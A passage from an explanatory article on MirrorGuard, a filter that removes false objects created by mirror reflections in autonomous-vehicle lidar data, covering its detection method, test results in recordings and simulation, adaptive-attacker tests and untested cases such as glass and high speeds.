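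Persistence alone doesn't show whether an object is real, but repeated measurements of where its points lie can. In track confirmation, a 3-of-5 rule counts the scans in which an object appears, and a false car in a mirror appears in nearly all of them. MirrorGuard instead counts the scans in which the object appears where the lidar could not have seen it directly. A real pedestrian with no suspected mirror in the way never becomes a candidate, even after standing in view for a minute.

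One scan isn't enough because the mirror's edges are uncertain and some suspected mirrors aren't mirrors. When Bouferroum and colleagues reduced the filter to checking whether candidates lay in the direction of a suspected mirror, only 58% of the points it removed from the real recordings were reflections. Restoring the test for points behind an opaque surface raised this to 91%, and the full filter, which also waits for confirmation, reached 98%.

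After confirming a candidate, MirrorGuard deletes its points and any neighbouring points that fit the same reflection. It then tracks the false object so that it can keep deleting its points if the tests fail for a few scans. Without tracking, the share of false points removed fell from 96.3% to 94.1% on the real recordings and from 98.7% to 85.7% in simulation. In one simulated scene it fell from 99.8% to 63.7%. However, tracking also accounted for most of the wrong removals in simulation.

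### Holding back part of the view

A filter that waits for four scans could let the false car through in the meantime or delay everything the lidar reports. MirrorGuard avoids both by holding only the points in suspect directions. It holds them for half a second, plus two more scans and processing time. If the filter confirms a reflection in that time, it can delete the false points from the earlier scans before the planner receives them.

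On the real recordings, the filter held an average of 4.9% of the points in a scan. In simulated attacks, the held points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after their scan, while all other points took 0.13 seconds. In 25 simulated drives without a mirror, the filter held no points.

Uber's action suppression in Tempe also waited for more evidence, but it held back hard braking in any emergency, wherever the object was. MirrorGuard still lets the car brake at once for a pedestrian in most directions. MirrorGuard also starts waiting when it finds a suspicious surface, which may be long before the car needs to brake.

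The delay could still be dangerous when an object in a suspect direction is real. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h had only 0.4 seconds to decide about a pedestrian 20 metres away. Reflective road signs are flat, upright and bright to a lidar, so they might count as possible mirrors too, and people often walk past them.

The filter could reduce the risk by immediately releasing any point closer than the suspected mirror, because a reflection always appears behind the mirror. Points from a pedestrian walking in front of it would then reach the planner without delay. The published design doesn't describe this exception.

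The hold adds little for its length. Without it, MirrorGuard would have removed 94.9% of the false points in the real recordings instead of 96.3%. On a fast road, it may be better to shorten the hold and rely on track confirmation to reject the few scans that get through.

### Results on recordings and in simulation

Bouferroum and colleagues tested the filter on nine recordings from the original experiments, covering three mirror sizes and three angles. They labelled the false points by hand in 224 scans. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the points that made up the false vehicle, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections.

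The filter left 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points untouched, but most of those points were far from the mirror. Behind the suspected mirrors, where mistakes are most likely, it wrongly removed 48 of 33,906 points, or 0.14%. This had little effect on detection. Autoware's detector found 3,296 real objects in the unfiltered recordings and still found 3,275 of them after filtering.

The researchers connected Autoware to a driving simulator to see whether the car would still stop. They ran ten drives at each of two mirror angles for every condition, then a smaller set at one angle with another car following behind.

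| Condition | Drives with a stop | Rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No mirror, with MirrorGuard | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Board in place, reflection switched off | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Mirror, no defence | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Mirror, with MirrorGuard | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The second row is a control, and it shows that the reflection caused the stops, not the board. At the angle used for the collision tests, Autoware's tracker raised the false car's existence probability to nearly 1. The real car stopped for a median of 0.88 seconds, but the car behind it, which took 1.75 seconds to react, hit it every time.

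The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the ten drives in each group differed only in when the software started, so they amount to a few scenes repeated many times. The car was also moving slowly, dropping to about 7 km/h in the turn even without an attack.

Of five detectors trained on labelled recordings from the same site, the best removed 98.4% of the false points, slightly more than MirrorGuard. But when its training left out the mirror angle used in the test, it removed an average of only 50% at the steepest and shallowest angles. MirrorGuard removed 96.6% on the same recordings. It uses no training data, and the physical rule it relies on, that light can't pass through an opaque board, holds at every angle.

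### How often does it remove something real?

MirrorGuard removed nothing in 27 simulated drives without an attack. At ten scans a second, their 4,844 scans would cover about eight minutes.

The real test without an attack was even shorter, with 459 scans from two public recordings of city driving, or about 46 seconds at the same rate. MirrorGuard removed none of the 64,006 points from objects on the car's path. Elsewhere it made three removals, all of dark real objects, an average of one every 15 seconds.

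Wrongly removing a real object beside the road may do no harm if the object stays there, but a dark parked car can pull out, and a pedestrian in dark clothes can step off the pavement. In the earlier example, a car met 200 new objects an hour, so a test of less than a minute would include only two or three. Hours of city driving would give a much better estimate of how often the filter removes a real object as it comes into view.

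### Attackers who know the filter

Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every detail of MirrorGuard and could make the reflection brighter, so that it no longer looks suspiciously dark. In one real recording, a white car's reflection was only 13.5% as bright as the background, no brighter than the other reflections, although a white car had seemed a likely choice for this attack.

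The researchers therefore brightened the false points in the data. At about twice the original brightness, the filter still removed 89.3% of them from the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, and the car didn't stop in any of ten simulated drives. With all brightness tests switched off, the filter removed 89.2% of the false points from the real recordings even when they were 100 times brighter. Without those tests, the filter can still remove most false points by their geometry, but it misses more of them in ordinary attacks.

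An attacker could also try to make the filter remove a real object's points by making a reflection appear beside it. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's. A real car as dark as the reflection kept all its points only when it was at least 3 metres from the reflection.

Making the mirror harder to find also had a modest effect. When the researchers deleted three-quarters of the points from the mirror's surface, the filter still removed 89% of the false object. All these tests altered recordings or simulations, and nobody built a physical attack designed to defeat the filter.

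### Speed, moving mirrors and glass

The real recordings were all made at about 8 km/h, with one lidar at one site. Faster driving leaves fewer scans for confirmation. On a straight simulated road, the false object appeared in 5 to 8 scans at 20 km/h and in 4 or 5 at 30 km/h, and MirrorGuard removed it at both speeds. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the false object in two of ten drives, and in those two the object appeared in only three scans.

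Autoware's tracker reported the object in at most one message on each of those two drives. A false object that is too brief for MirrorGuard to detect may therefore also be too brief for the tracker to confirm, so the two methods complement each other. This would not hold for a car that reacts to the first detection. The researchers also did not test speeds above 35 km/h.

MirrorGuard covers false objects created by a single flat, stationary mirror. It doesn't cover curved mirrors, reflections that involve a second shiny surface, or moving mirrors such as the one Nagata and colleagues used. It doesn't address hiding attacks either, although Yahia and colleagues also used a mirror to make a traffic cone disappear from the lidar data. Neither the attack nor the defence has road results for rain or fog.

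No independent group appears to have repeated the MirrorGuard tests, which date from November 2026. Nagata and colleagues provide separate evidence that mirrors create false points, but not that this filter removes them.

Glass may be the hardest everyday case. In the recordings without an attack, which included a row of shopfronts, MirrorGuard removed nothing on the car's path, but Bouferroum and colleagues say glazed buildings and wet roads still need dedicated tests. A window can reflect a car across the street while letting the lidar detect a person on the other side. If a glass bus shelter were detected as a mirror, someone in dark clothes behind it could meet the same criteria as a reflection, because they would be seen through a flat, upright surface, dimmer than the background and present in every scan.
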